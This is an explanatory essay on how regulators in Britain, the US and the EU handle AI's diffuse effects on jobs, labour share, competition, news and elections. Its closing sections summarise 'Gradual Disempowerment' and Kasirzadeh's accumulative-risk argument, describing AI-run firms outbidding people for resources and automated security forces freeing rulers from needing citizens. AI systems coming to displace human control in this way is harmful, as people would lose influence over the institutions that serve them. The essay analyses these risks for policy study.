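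Layoff notices can't capture a change like this, and the unemployment rate may barely reflect it. A graduate who wanted an accounting job but works in a café counts as employed. One who enrols for another degree and isn't looking for work doesn't count as unemployed either. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the rate comes from a monthly household survey and that establishing who is unemployed is harder than it seems. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that American employers shed 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%. These figures show that the unemployment rate can improve while hiring stalls, though one month's figures prove nothing about AI.

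It is unclear how much of the gap is due to AI. The researchers also point to higher interest rates and to companies reversing their pandemic hiring spree. The trend line is another weak point, because white-collar jobs might not have kept growing at their earlier rate. The study's comparison of job adverts is somewhat better evidence. In industries where AI use is widespread, the share of adverts for entry-level posts was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the broader economy it hardly moved.

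*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports similar evidence. Among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. A slowdown concentrated in finance and technology might also produce these differences, though one that hit everyone equally wouldn't. British officials raised the same difficulty about their own figures. There is now fairly good evidence that AI has had some effect on young office workers, but nobody has shown that it accounts for most of the 1.5 million.

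Lawmakers could change what employers have to report. In 2025 New York State added a question about automation to its layoff notices. According to news reports, none of the hundreds of companies that filed a notice in the first few months answered yes, and employers have little to gain by doing so. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced that November would go further by making large companies report the posts they left unfilled because of AI as well as the people they dismissed. Those reports would show hiring lost to AI only if managers knew why they had stopped hiring and were willing to admit it. The bill would not give the Department of Labor any power to make companies resume hiring.

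### Workers' share of income

In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, which is everything people and firms earn from producing goods and services, including wages, profits and rents. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of the country's income.

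Workers' share of income can fall while their pay rises. If workers receive $50 of every $100, and their pay then grows by 3% while total income grows by 5%, they have $51.50 out of $105, or about 49%. Something similar has been happening in the United States. Profits from current production rose by $206 billion in the third quarter, after rising by $384 billion in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

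The decline in the labour share is much older than generative AI. On a different official measure, which gives higher figures, the share hovered around 63% until the end of the twentieth century and then began to fall. The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) compared the latest drop with earlier business cycles and found little sign of anything new. The share usually rises in a recession and falls during the recovery, and it has followed much the same path since the pandemic. As in previous cycles, the fall came from within industries rather than from a shift towards industries that employ few people. Economists' explanations for the long decline include technology in general, the rise of a few very large "superstar" firms, and wider margins between prices and costs.

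This is good evidence against reading the 49.6% as a measure of AI's impact, but weaker evidence that AI has no part in it. The researchers published in June, before the third-quarter figures, and their breakdown by industry stopped in 2024. AI would also be expected to reduce workers' share within industries, for example by letting an insurer process the same claims with fewer staff, so the pattern they found can't separate AI from other causes. Recent quarters are also hard to compare. WSWS's *Labor share of income hits record low as corporate profits soar* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal columnist's calculation of 51% for the first quarter, but statisticians have since revised the accounts.

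No labour ministry is responsible for keeping up labour's share of income, whatever causes it to fall, and none would have the means, because finance ministries and legislatures control taxes and public spending. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on new jobs in care, education and public services, which would take an act of Congress. If superstar firms and wide profit margins are causing the fall, the problem is closer to the work of competition authorities.

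### What the CMA can do without finding an offence

The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies that form cartels or abuse a dominant position, and also has three powers that do not depend on wrongdoing.

| Power | What the CMA must establish | What it can then impose |
|---|---|---|
| Merger control | One business has gained ownership of another, or enough influence over it, and the deal substantially lessens competition in a UK market or probably will | A ban, the sale of a business, or conditions on conduct |
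| Market investigation | Some feature of a market prevents, restricts or distorts competition | The sale of businesses, or rules for every firm in the market |
| Designation under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | A very large firm has entrenched market power and a "position of strategic significance" in a digital activity | Rules of conduct, and wider interventions to open up the market, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaches |

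Market investigations show how far these powers reach. In 2009 the CMA's predecessor ordered BAA, which owned most of the big airports around London and in Scotland, to sell three of them. It concluded that travellers and airlines would be better off if the airports competed, though BAA had done nothing illegal. No labour ministry in Britain or America has a comparable power over employers.

Designation is the newest of the three and came into force in January 2025. A designation lasts five years and applies only to firms with a turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. A firm can have strategic significance because of its size, because many other businesses depend on it, because it could extend its power into other activities, or because it can substantially influence how other businesses behave. The last of these does not cover political influence. In October 2025 the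 CMA designated Google in general search, which includes AI answers in search results but not its Gemini assistant, and then Apple and Google in mobile platforms.

The CMA had begun studying the AI industry before it had this power. Its 2023 review of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, covered competition and consumer protection and left matters such as safety, copyright and privacy to government and other regulators. The review found an active market that might or might not stay competitive, depending on whether new developers could get the data, computing power and money they needed. By April 2024 the CMA was more worried. It had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments linking the same few companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, and feared that firms already controlling the essential inputs and the routes to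 customers would use these links to shield themselves from rivals.

That described a cumulative harm within the CMA's own field. The CMA responded mainly by scrutinising individual deals more closely, but found them either harmless or outside its merger powers. Amazon's investment in Anthropic did not meet the size thresholds for a merger. Google had not gained enough influence over Anthropic for their deal to count as one. When Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot developer, the CMA inventively treated the hiring as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection had not been a strong competitor.

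The CMA took longest to review the largest partnership, between Microsoft and OpenAI. In December 2023 it began examining whether Microsoft, which had put billions of dollars into OpenAI, had in effect taken control of it. Merger law recognises three levels of control: material influence over a company's policy, control in practice, and ownership of a controlling stake. A move from one level to the next can count as a new merger. In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had acquired material influence in 2019 and had not moved to a higher level since. There was therefore no new merger to review, and the four-month deadline for reviewing the 2019 one had long passed. OpenAI had also become less dependent on Microsoft for computing power during the inquiry. Joel Bamford, the official in charge, said the decision should not be taken as a "clean bill of health" for the partnership.

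Bamford had a point. The decision settled only whether the CMA could use its merger powers, not whether the partnership harmed competition. A market investigation could have examined all 90 links together, as the BAA inquiry did with seven airports. So this gap is due more to the CMA's choice of tool than to the limits of its remit.

### The FTC's study and the president's control

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to hand over information for a study even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it used this power on Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, and its staff published their report on 17 January 2025. The cloud companies had obtained a share of their AI partners' revenue or equity and certain rights to be consulted or to exert control. The developers had promised to spend much of the investment on their investors'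 cloud services. Staff thought such terms could make it harder for a developer to switch suppliers, give the investors sensitive information about a competitor, and leave other companies short of computing power and engineers.

The report alleged no violation and imposed no penalties or requirements. To block a merger, the FTC generally has to persuade a judge that the merger's effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", in the words of the Clayton Act of 1914. The US has no equivalent of the British market investigation, in which the competition authority can itself order a company to sell part of its business even if the company has broken no law.

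Trump took office three days after publication. In March 2025 he dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, although the statute allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued and won in the lower courts. In September the Supreme Court let her dismissal take effect while it considered the case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, and at the hearing that December most justices seemed inclined to side with the president. By then only Republicans remained on the commission. The AI Action Plan had also directed the FTC to review investigations begun under President Biden, to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation".

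Despite all this, the FTC kept its powers, and Trump's appointees continued to act against big technology companies. The commission reportedly kept open a broad investigation of Microsoft that covered its cloud and AI businesses. But a president who can remove commissioners at will can also discourage them from bringing a case against a company he favours. The clearest American remedy affecting AI came from the Justice Department's older lawsuit over search. In September 2025 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app, so that it could not extend its dominance in search to chatbots by the same means. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies had begun to compete with Google.

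### Competitive markets that need fewer people

Suppose ten payroll companies each have a tenth of the market and employ 100 clerks. Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. Here it is 10 × 10², or 1,000. The American agencies call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800. Each company now buys the same software and cuts its staff to 30. Employment falls from 1,000 to 300, but the index is still 1,000. If the companies pass on some of the savings, prices fall too. An authority would have no grounds to intervene, and would probably regard the outcome as competition working well. Stronger competition might have made the companies buy the software sooner.

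The CMA's statutory duty is to promote competition "for the benefit of consumers", but its enforcement can also protect workers. In March 2025 the CMA fined several sports broadcasters more than £4 million in total for sharing information about what they paid freelancers. The American agencies' merger guidelines also cover deals between employers who compete for the same staff. Both address the harm done when employers stop bidding against each other for workers. The ten payroll companies still bid against each other, but they need far fewer clerks.

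Political influence is outside the test for a similar reason. An authority reviewing a merger looks at prices, quality, innovation and choice. It considers whether the merged company would have twice as many lobbyists, or be harder for ministers to refuse, only so far as this affects competition. American law was once less clear-cut. Senator John Sherman defended the Sherman Act of 1890 by comparing monopolists to kings, and in the 1960s the Supreme Court still gave weight to preserving small local businesses. Since the late 1970s judges have concentrated on harm to consumers. Robert Pitofsky, who later chaired the FTC, objected in *The Political Content of Antitrust* (1979) that excluding political values was bad history and bad policy.

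A serious objection to Pitofsky is that an official who could block a merger because the buyer would become too influential could also block one because the buyer supported the opposition. The fight over the FTC's independence makes that risk easy to imagine. Narrow tests protect companies from this and are easier for courts to check. Enforcement may also limit political power indirectly, since a company that has to sell half its business usually has less money to spend on lobbying. But that helps only when the power comes from one firm's dominance. A whole industry can gain influence because governments depend on its products, even if its firms compete vigorously with each other.

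British ministers can intervene in a merger on public interest grounds listed in the Enterprise Act 2002, which include financial stability and media plurality, and they can add new grounds with Parliament's approval. Employment is not on the list. If ministers added it, they could consider job losses when one payroll company bought another, but the power would still not cover ten payroll companies buying the same software.

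## What media and electoral regulators can do about AI and public debate

A regulator can deal with a fake video of a politician much more easily than with a gradual change in where people get their news and advice. Somebody made the video and posted it on a particular day, and the politician can say whether it is real. The gradual change has no single offender or date, since it happens as millions of people ask a chatbot instead of opening a newspaper, and as AI writes more of what they read. Media and electoral regulators also face a constraint that competition authorities mostly don't, because the speech they regulate includes citizens' criticism of the government.

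### What the Online Safety Act covers

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 applies to services where users share content with each other, to search services and to pornography providers. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that this covered about 150,000 companies. Social media and search companies must assess the risk that users will come across illegal content, and take proportionate steps to reduce it. If children are likely to use the service, the company must also protect them from some legal material, such as pornography. Ofcom checks the companies' systems and does not rule on individual posts.

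Most misinformation is legal and so falls outside these duties. Breeze told the hearing that Parliament had "explicitly decided" to leave it out, except where it harms children. Ofcom normally has no power to act on a post that wrongly claims a party plans to tax pensions, even if two million adults read it.

Two criminal offences cover some falsehoods. One is foreign interference, which Breeze described as a foreign actor trying to influence British democracy improperly. Ofcom would need at least reasonable grounds for tracing the post to that actor. The other is sending information known to be false with the intent to cause harm. A man who believes the pension story and shares it with his friends commits neither offence. He may still see less of such material, since Breeze noted that some companies operating across borders act against misinformation in response to the EU's Digital Services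 Act.

Whether the British Act covers a chatbot depends on how the product works. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot is outside the rules if it lets people interact only with the chatbot, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot produce pornography. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), the two ministers called the Act's application to generative AI "uneven". Parliament has since given the government a power to extend the Act.

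The consultation on how to use that power opened in December 2026. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) explains that Ofcom's investigation of X over Grok's sexualised images could not cover the standalone Grok service in the same way. Once the new regulations bring a service fully into scope, Ofcom will be able to fine its provider up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But the proposals concern only illegal content, so they would not stop a chatbot from giving voters a lopsided but lawful account of their council's budget.

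Even illegal content is hard to act against when no human wrote it. In a Lords debate on the new power, Baroness Kidron, who campaigns for children's safety online, spoke about children whom a chatbot had entrapped. She complained that police do not recognise a chatbot as a person, so "there is no perpetrator to pursue" (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)). Political falsehoods raise the same difficulty, because an offence that requires knowledge and intent is hard to apply to software.

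Ofcom measures how people's habits are gradually changing. In a June strategy document, Ofcom (2026) reported that 54% of adults used AI tools such as ChatGPT, up from 31% in 2024, and that 22% of internet users said they had seen fake or deceptive images or videos. By November about two thirds of adults and eight in ten children were using chatbots, some of them for companionship, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Ofcom is also studying how chatbots' language affects people's trust in them. However, no level of use or trust would oblige it to act. It says it has a "bias against intervention", and it fulfils its duty to promote media literacy mainly by giving advice, such as the ten recommendations to platforms and broadcasters recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications adopted recommendations on how to promote media literacy* (2026).

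### Media plurality without a merger

Ofcom's older responsibility for *media plurality* comes closer to addressing structural harm. Plurality means that people can get news from a range of independent sources, so that no single owner has too much influence over public opinion. Ofcom reviews the rules on media ownership every three years, and the culture secretary can ask it to examine whether a media merger is against the public interest. Like the CMA's merger powers, this power doesn't require anyone to have broken the law, but it applies only when there is a merger or acquisition.

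An AI company can gain influence over the news without buying a news outlet. Search engines now put AI summaries above their links, and interface, a European think tank, cites evidence that people who see these summaries are less likely to click through to the original articles. It expects small outlets and those that depend on advertising to suffer most. If a local newspaper loses its readers this way and closes, ministers have no merger to refer to Ofcom.

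Officials anticipated part of this problem. Ofcom's *The future of media plurality in the UK* warned that online intermediaries, such as search engines and social networks, controlled which news sources were prominent and did not explain clearly enough how they did so. Ofcom's *Media plurality and online news* (2022) then set out options for regulation, two weeks before the launch of ChatGPT. A year later Yih-Choung Teh, Ofcom's strategy director, told peers that younger people increasingly got news from social media, which only about 30% of them trusted, compared with more than 80% for the public service broadcasters. He said that algorithmic recommendation called into question "whether our frameworks are effective" (Communications and Digital Committee, *Large language models*, 2023).

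The same committee returned to the question in 2024, in the UK Parliament report *The future of news*. Ofcom had asked in 2021 for the merger test to include online news publishers, and three years later the government was still consulting on it. Ministers planned to leave out aggregators and online intermediaries, partly because of the number of firms involved. The peers found this "oddly short sighted", since technology companies that write news summaries are increasingly acting as publishers, and the rules could be limited to the largest firms. Their proposal would be useful if an AI company tried to buy a newspaper group, but would do less if the company drew away the group's readers without buying it.

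Chatbots also make plurality harder to measure. Suppose a woman who used to read the *Guardian* and the *Telegraph* now gets her news from a chatbot that draws on both. Her news still comes from two newsrooms, but one company now selects what she reads, where two did before. A regulator that counted only newsrooms would miss most of what had changed.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has come closest to offering a remedy. In January 2026 it proposed making Google let publishers keep their articles out of its AI summaries. That might help newspapers bargain for payment, but the CMA has no duty to decide how many independent newsrooms the country needs.

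### What the Electoral Commission can enforce

The UK's Electoral Commission mainly regulates money in politics. It registers parties, publishes their donations and enforces their spending limits. It also enforces rules on *imprints*, the statements on campaign material that identify who is behind it. Its maximum fine is £20,000 per offence, which large parties can treat as a cost of doing business.

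The Representation of the People Bill, which the government introduced in February 2026, would strengthen the Commission in these areas. Ministers intend to raise the maximum fine to £500,000, let the Commission pursue offences by individual candidates, and give it a clear legal basis for sharing information with other regulators (UK government, *Electoral Commission*, 2026). Small campaign groups would have to put imprints on their unpaid online posts, but individuals would be exempt, to protect "free expression" (UK government, *Imprints*, 2026). Peers were still scrutinising the bill in late November (Kambo, *Loose ends*, 2026). Ministers expect it to become law before the next general election, which must take place by August 2029 (SPICe Spotlight, *The Representation of the People Bill*, 2026).

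An imprint shows who published a video but leaves voters to judge whether it is true, so a party could comply and still mislead them. Spending limits restrain influence only as long as influence costs money. If a party can use AI to write a hundred versions of a leaflet for the price of one, its spending return looks the same as if it had written only one.

Vijay Rangarajan, the Commission's chief executive, openly acknowledged these limits at a Conservative conference meeting in October 2026, saying that the Commission was set up to deal with "money and people", but that "it's all about information now" (Ball, 2026, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*). During the local elections in May, his staff tested an AI system for finding deepfakes. It scanned about three million posts and flagged 147, and people judged ten misleading enough to refer to the police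 or the social media companies. The Commission wants to warn candidates within three hours of a fake appearing, since finding the culprit can take months.

The count of ten posts in three million includes only the kind of material the staff were looking for, though it is reassuring, and Rangarajan said the posts had had little effect. The Commission looks for material that could undermine the election itself and does not judge candidates' rival claims. One example is a video during Ireland's 2025 presidential election that falsely showed Catherine Connolly, the eventual winner, withdrawing and urged her supporters not to vote.

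Rangarajan's other example falls between a fake and a gradual change. During a campaign, a platform's algorithm starts showing people more posts from neighbours with one political view and fewer from those with another. Every post is genuine, but readers conclude that their neighbours have changed their minds. Rangarajan, who did not name the platform, said the Commission thought it had already detected some of this and that there was "no legislative solution in the UK's toolbox". If he is right, the Commission can't act because no rule forbids the change, even though there may be a company to hold responsible and a date on which the algorithm changed.

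British law is also patchy on outright fakes. A candidate can lose a seat for knowingly making false statements about an opponent's personal character, as the Labour MP Phil Woolas did in 2010, but that law does not cover false claims about a candidate's politics. In October 2025 a fake video showed the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK. He reported it to the police, who decided it did not meet the legal test for a crime. A victim who can identify the video's maker can sue for defamation, but at great expense.

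*Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that ministers refused to ban such fakes in a Lords debate at the end of November 2026, arguing that there is no reliable way to tell what AI has made. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because Connolly knew that she had not withdrawn, and a law could forbid the impersonation whatever software was used. Detection matters more when a politician dismisses as fake a damaging recording that may be real.

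### The Federal Election Commission's refusal

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), America's campaign finance regulator, declined to start writing a rule on deepfakes in September 2024, less than two months before the presidential election. A federal statute forbids candidates and their agents from fraudulently claiming to speak for an opponent in a way that damages the opponent. In 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen had asked the FEC to make clear by regulation that this covers deliberately deceptive AI material. After taking comments for months, the commission instead issued an interpretation that the statute applies to fraudulent misrepresentation by any technology, including AI.

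The FEC's reading of the law was defensible, and perhaps the only one available to it. Its Republican chairman, Sean Cooksey, had argued that Congress had not given it the power to regulate AI. But the interpretation did not broaden the statute, which does not generally cover a supporter who makes a fake on his own initiative. It is also unclear whether attributing invented words to an opponent counts as posing as her representative.

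Since then the FEC has been unable to fully enforce its existing rules. It has six seats and needs four votes for most important decisions. After resignations and President Trump's removal of a Democratic commissioner, it fell below four members in May 2025, and only two remained at the start of 2026. Without a quorum it could not open investigations, impose penalties or issue the rule it had declined to write in 2024.

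Another agency, the Federal Communications Commission, punished the best-known American fake. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant responsible, $6 million for displaying a false telephone number on the calls, which is illegal whether or not the voice is fake. A jury later acquitted Kramer of criminal charges.

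### The EU's duty to look for risks

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess, at least once a year, the *systemic risks* their services create. These include negative effects on civic discourse and elections. Companies must then take reasonable and proportionate measures against the risks they find, such as changing how they recommend posts, and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission supervises them and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

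This duty applies even when no post is illegal. If Rangarajan's platform operated in Germany, the Commission could demand documents about its algorithm and ask whether the company had considered how changing it would affect an election. In principle the duty also covers gradual change. In 2025 German media organisations complained to their national regulator that Google's AI summaries threatened media diversity and so created a systemic risk. OpenAI reported that year that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU. That is far above the threshold, but the duties apply only after the Commission formally designates a service.

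Enforcement has so far been most successful where a breach is easy to define. The European Commission opened a case against X in December 2023, partly over whether the platform was doing enough to counter information manipulation. Two years later it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. It found that X misled users by selling the blue tick that had once marked authentic accounts, kept an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and obstructed researchers who wanted its public data. The decision did not cover information manipulation. X challenged it in court.

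It is easier for a regulator to check whether a platform's advertising archive works than to show that the platform has damaged civic discourse, because showing damage requires knowing what the discussion would have been like without the platform. In December 2024, for example, the European Commission opened a case against TikTok after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election. A year later, TikTok had promised to improve its advertising archive, but the Commission had not decided whether the company had failed to protect the election.

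### Why these remits are narrow

An early version of the Online Safety Bill would have made the largest platforms deal with content that was legal but harmful to adults. Michelle Donelan, then culture secretary, removed this requirement in November 2022 after critics, many from her own party, warned that it would lead companies to delete lawful opinions.

Critics argued, with good reason, that a company risks an enormous fine if it leaves up a post it should have removed, but loses almost nothing if it deletes a lawful one. If the rule is vague, it makes sense for the company to delete anything doubtful. "Misleading" is a very vague word in politics, where parties disagree over what immigration costs or whether a tax cut will pay for itself, and each side sincerely believes the other is deceiving the public. Confident judgments can also be wrong. Facebook removed posts claiming that the Covid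 virus was man-made until May 2021. It reversed the policy because scientists and governments were taking the question seriously again.

The problem is worse when the state makes the judgment, because ministers are usually on one side of the argument. Legal independence helps, but ministers can take it away. Since 2022 they have been able to steer the Electoral Commission through a policy statement, a power that Lord Evans, a former chair of the Committee on Standards in Public Life, compared to "giving a toddler a gun". The bill would abolish that power, but the opposition peer Baroness Finn wants to keep it, according to Unlock Democracy's *Electoral Commission Independence in the House of Lords*. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* reports similar worries about ministers' wide new power to amend the Act for AI content. A narrow remit limits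 how much a government can use a regulator to silence its critics.

American courts limit how far regulators can go. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts for its users as expression, so a law against political bias in algorithms would be very hard to defend. California restricted deceptive election videos after a man published a parody of Kamala Harris that imitated her voice, but a federal judge struck the law down in 2025. A fake can deceive some viewers even when others recognize it as parody, so a rule strict enough to prevent the deception will often restrict parody too.

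The free-speech argument against regulation is stronger still for the gradual change. A person who prefers a chatbot's summary to the local paper is exercising the freedom to read what they like, and nobody has deceived them. To reverse that choice, a regulator would need an official view of what people ought to read.

Britain has stricter rules for broadcasters, which must report news with due impartiality and may not carry paid political advertisements. The UK Parliament's *Amendment 223 to Representation of the People Bill* would extend the advertising ban to online video and audio. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the existing ban in 2013, by nine votes to eight, so free speech does not rule out every duty of balance. But a chatbot gives each person a different answer in private, whereas everyone who watches a news bulletin sees the same thing and Ofcom can play the recording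 after a complaint. To enforce impartiality in chatbots, Ofcom would have to read people's conversations or rely on test questions, which may not resemble what people really ask.

These objections are much weaker when regulators only seek information. The fact-checking charity Full Fact wants Britain to require platforms to address risks to democracy, with the duty covering their systems rather than individual posts. Full Fact's *Upgrade the Online Safety Act* also proposes letting Ofcom demand the information it needs to check platforms' work. Full Fact's *Electoral Commission powers* makes a similar case for the Electoral Commission, arguing that permission to share information is of limited use without the tools to obtain it. With such powers, regulators could learn how an algorithm changed before an election without telling anyone what to publish. American courts may reject even this.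 In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they handled misinformation and extremism, because the reports themselves forced companies to speak on controversial subjects.

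## How effects in one domain feed effects in another

When the payroll clerks' office shrinks, people who would have worked there pay less income tax, never join the clerks' union and may move away, leaving the local newspaper with fewer readers. These are *cross-domain effects*, in which a change in one domain, such as employment, causes a change in another, such as politics. Most are small, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious argument that they could add up to a catastrophe.

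### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues ask why the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well. Part of the answer is deliberate effort, such as voting, striking, boycotting companies and arguing with each other. But they think it may matter more that these systems have always needed people. This protection is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Customers have money to spend mainly because somebody pays them to work. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given even harsh rulers a reason to run schools and avoid provoking a revolt. In culture, an idea that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them.

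AI could remove companies' and governments' need for people's work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to work that the machines couldn't do. If AI does nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, people will have much less work to move on to. Companies would have to replace people to keep up with competitors that did, and governments would feel similar pressure from rival states. People would also be less able to influence companies and governments deliberately. Clerks can't pressure a company by striking if it no longer employs them, and a ruler with automated security forces doesn't have to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd.

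In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but decide less and less. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to get necessities.

The argument requires AI to replace people almost everywhere, not just in payroll offices, which is a demanding condition. The historical evidence for it is mixed. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which live on revenue from oil or similar sources and can ignore their citizens more easily because they don't need to tax them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them less democratic.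 Institutions that developed while rulers needed people may survive after that need ends, at least for a time.

### Why the systems may not protect each other

One objection is that people who lost influence in one system could use the others to win it back, since the state regulates companies, voters discipline the state, and public opinion restrains both. Kulveit and colleagues reply with three claims.

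The links between systems can arguably carry harmful influence as easily as helpful influence. A government can use its power over companies to protect the public, but companies can also use their money to persuade a government not to. The tobacco industry did this for decades while also working to shape public attitudes. An employer that saves on wages by automating has more to spend on lobbying against limits to automation, and if the lobbying succeeds, it can automate more.

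Their most original claim concerns the *shifted burden*, which arises when a repair in one domain relies on another and leaves that other domain more exposed. Suppose the government taxes AI companies and pays a former payroll clerk what she used to earn. Because she now receives money from the government instead of paying taxes to it, the government no longer loses revenue if she stops cooperating, and she could lose her income if it turns against her. She is still far better off with the payment than without it, but a ministry that looked only at household incomes would record a complete success and miss her new dependence on a government that has less need of her.

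Fixing a problem in one domain can shift the burden to another. A state that protects people from harmful AI-made culture gains power over what they read and watch. Giving citizens more direct control over the state instead leaves it more exposed to whatever is changing their opinions.

People who depend on the state can still have political power. British pensioners rely heavily on the state pension, and governments have been very reluctant to cut it because pensioners vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those governments still need the work and taxes of the pensioners' children. Nobody knows whether votes alone would protect people who depend on the state, since no electorate has ever had to rely only on votes.

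Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the same incentives act on every system at once, so there may be no unaffected system left to correct the others. AI companies oppose rules that would reduce their profits, states compete for economic and military advantage, and some people who have relationships with AI companions want others to accept those relationships. None of this requires people or AIs to conspire. The paper suggests remedies such as progressive taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight of critical decisions. Its authors expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more people gain by evading it, and they write that nobody has a plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

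### Damage that accumulates until a shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives a related account with a more severe outcome. In what Kasirzadeh calls *accumulative* risk, many smaller disruptions weaken a society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Most discussion of AI catastrophe instead concerns what she calls *decisive* risk, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster.

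Her example is set in 2040. Nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 are gone, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake content has made reasoned public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information riot, and governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into wars, though a more resilient society might have survived the same blackout.

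Kasirzadeh's account differs from simple cumulative harm because the losses make each other worse, as when distrust turns a power cut into a riot. It also differs from gradual disempowerment, which needs no shock and can happen while institutions keep running smoothly. The account is only partly about structural harm, since criminals, bioterrorists and hostile states do much of the damage it describes.

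One objection to Kasirzadeh's argument is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is much more interconnected, citing the Covid-19 pandemic, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but poor evidence that they are irreversible, because most economies recovered. Another objection is that her model is too complex to be useful. She replies that the complexity is real and that researchers should build simulations and look for early warning signs.

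She also describes a "risk fragmentation problem", in which separate ways of classifying AI risks leave gaps where harm can build up unnoticed. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that each watch a sector and share data, with centralised control reserved for the most advanced AI. One can therefore take these dangers very seriously and still favour sectoral regulators, provided that they share information.

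### What links do to a forecast

A simple calculation can illustrate why effects between domains might matter, though its numbers are not estimates. In this example, the economy, culture and the state each have an index of lost influence, from 0 (people have lost none) to 1 (they have lost all of it). Each index starts at 0.10 and rises every year by 0.01 because of changes within its own domain, plus 0.05 times the sum of the other two indices.

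In the first year each index rises by 0.01 + 0.05 × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.02, to 0.12. In the second it rises by 0.022, because the other two are now higher. As all three move together, each year's value is 1.1 times the previous one plus 0.01, so the index is 0.2 × 1.1^*t* − 0.1 after *t* years, or about 0.42 after ten. A regulator that considered only changes within its own domain would forecast 0.20 for the tenth year. One that assumed the first year's rise of 0.02 would repeat every year would still forecast only 0.30.

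| Assumption | Index after ten years | Year in which it reaches 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| No links between domains | 0.20 | 15 |
| Links of 0.05 | 0.42 | 6 |
| Links of 0.05, but one regulator stops its own domain's yearly 0.01 | 0.31 in that domain | 9 |
| Links half as strong | 0.29 | 9 |
| Links of 0.05, with pushback that undoes 15% of each index every year | 0.14 | Never |

The basic worry about sectoral regulation is that a regulator can do everything within its remit perfectly and its domain's index will still rise. If the regulator stops the yearly increase of 0.01 that comes from its own domain, the index still passes 0.25 in year 9 because the other two domains keep pushing it up.

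But the result depends entirely on the assumed links. Nobody has measured the 0.05, and if the true figure is close to zero, the sectoral forecast is right. The links could also work the other way. Clerks who lose their jobs might vote for a party that restrains automation, which would be *negative feedback*, a response that reduces the change that caused it. The links add 10% of the index each year, so negative feedback that removes 15% each year would outweigh them, and the index would rise towards 0.20 without exceeding it.

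### AI answers in search

AI Overviews, the AI summaries Google shows above its search results, may affect competition, jobs and politics. Researchers have measured some of these effects much better than others.

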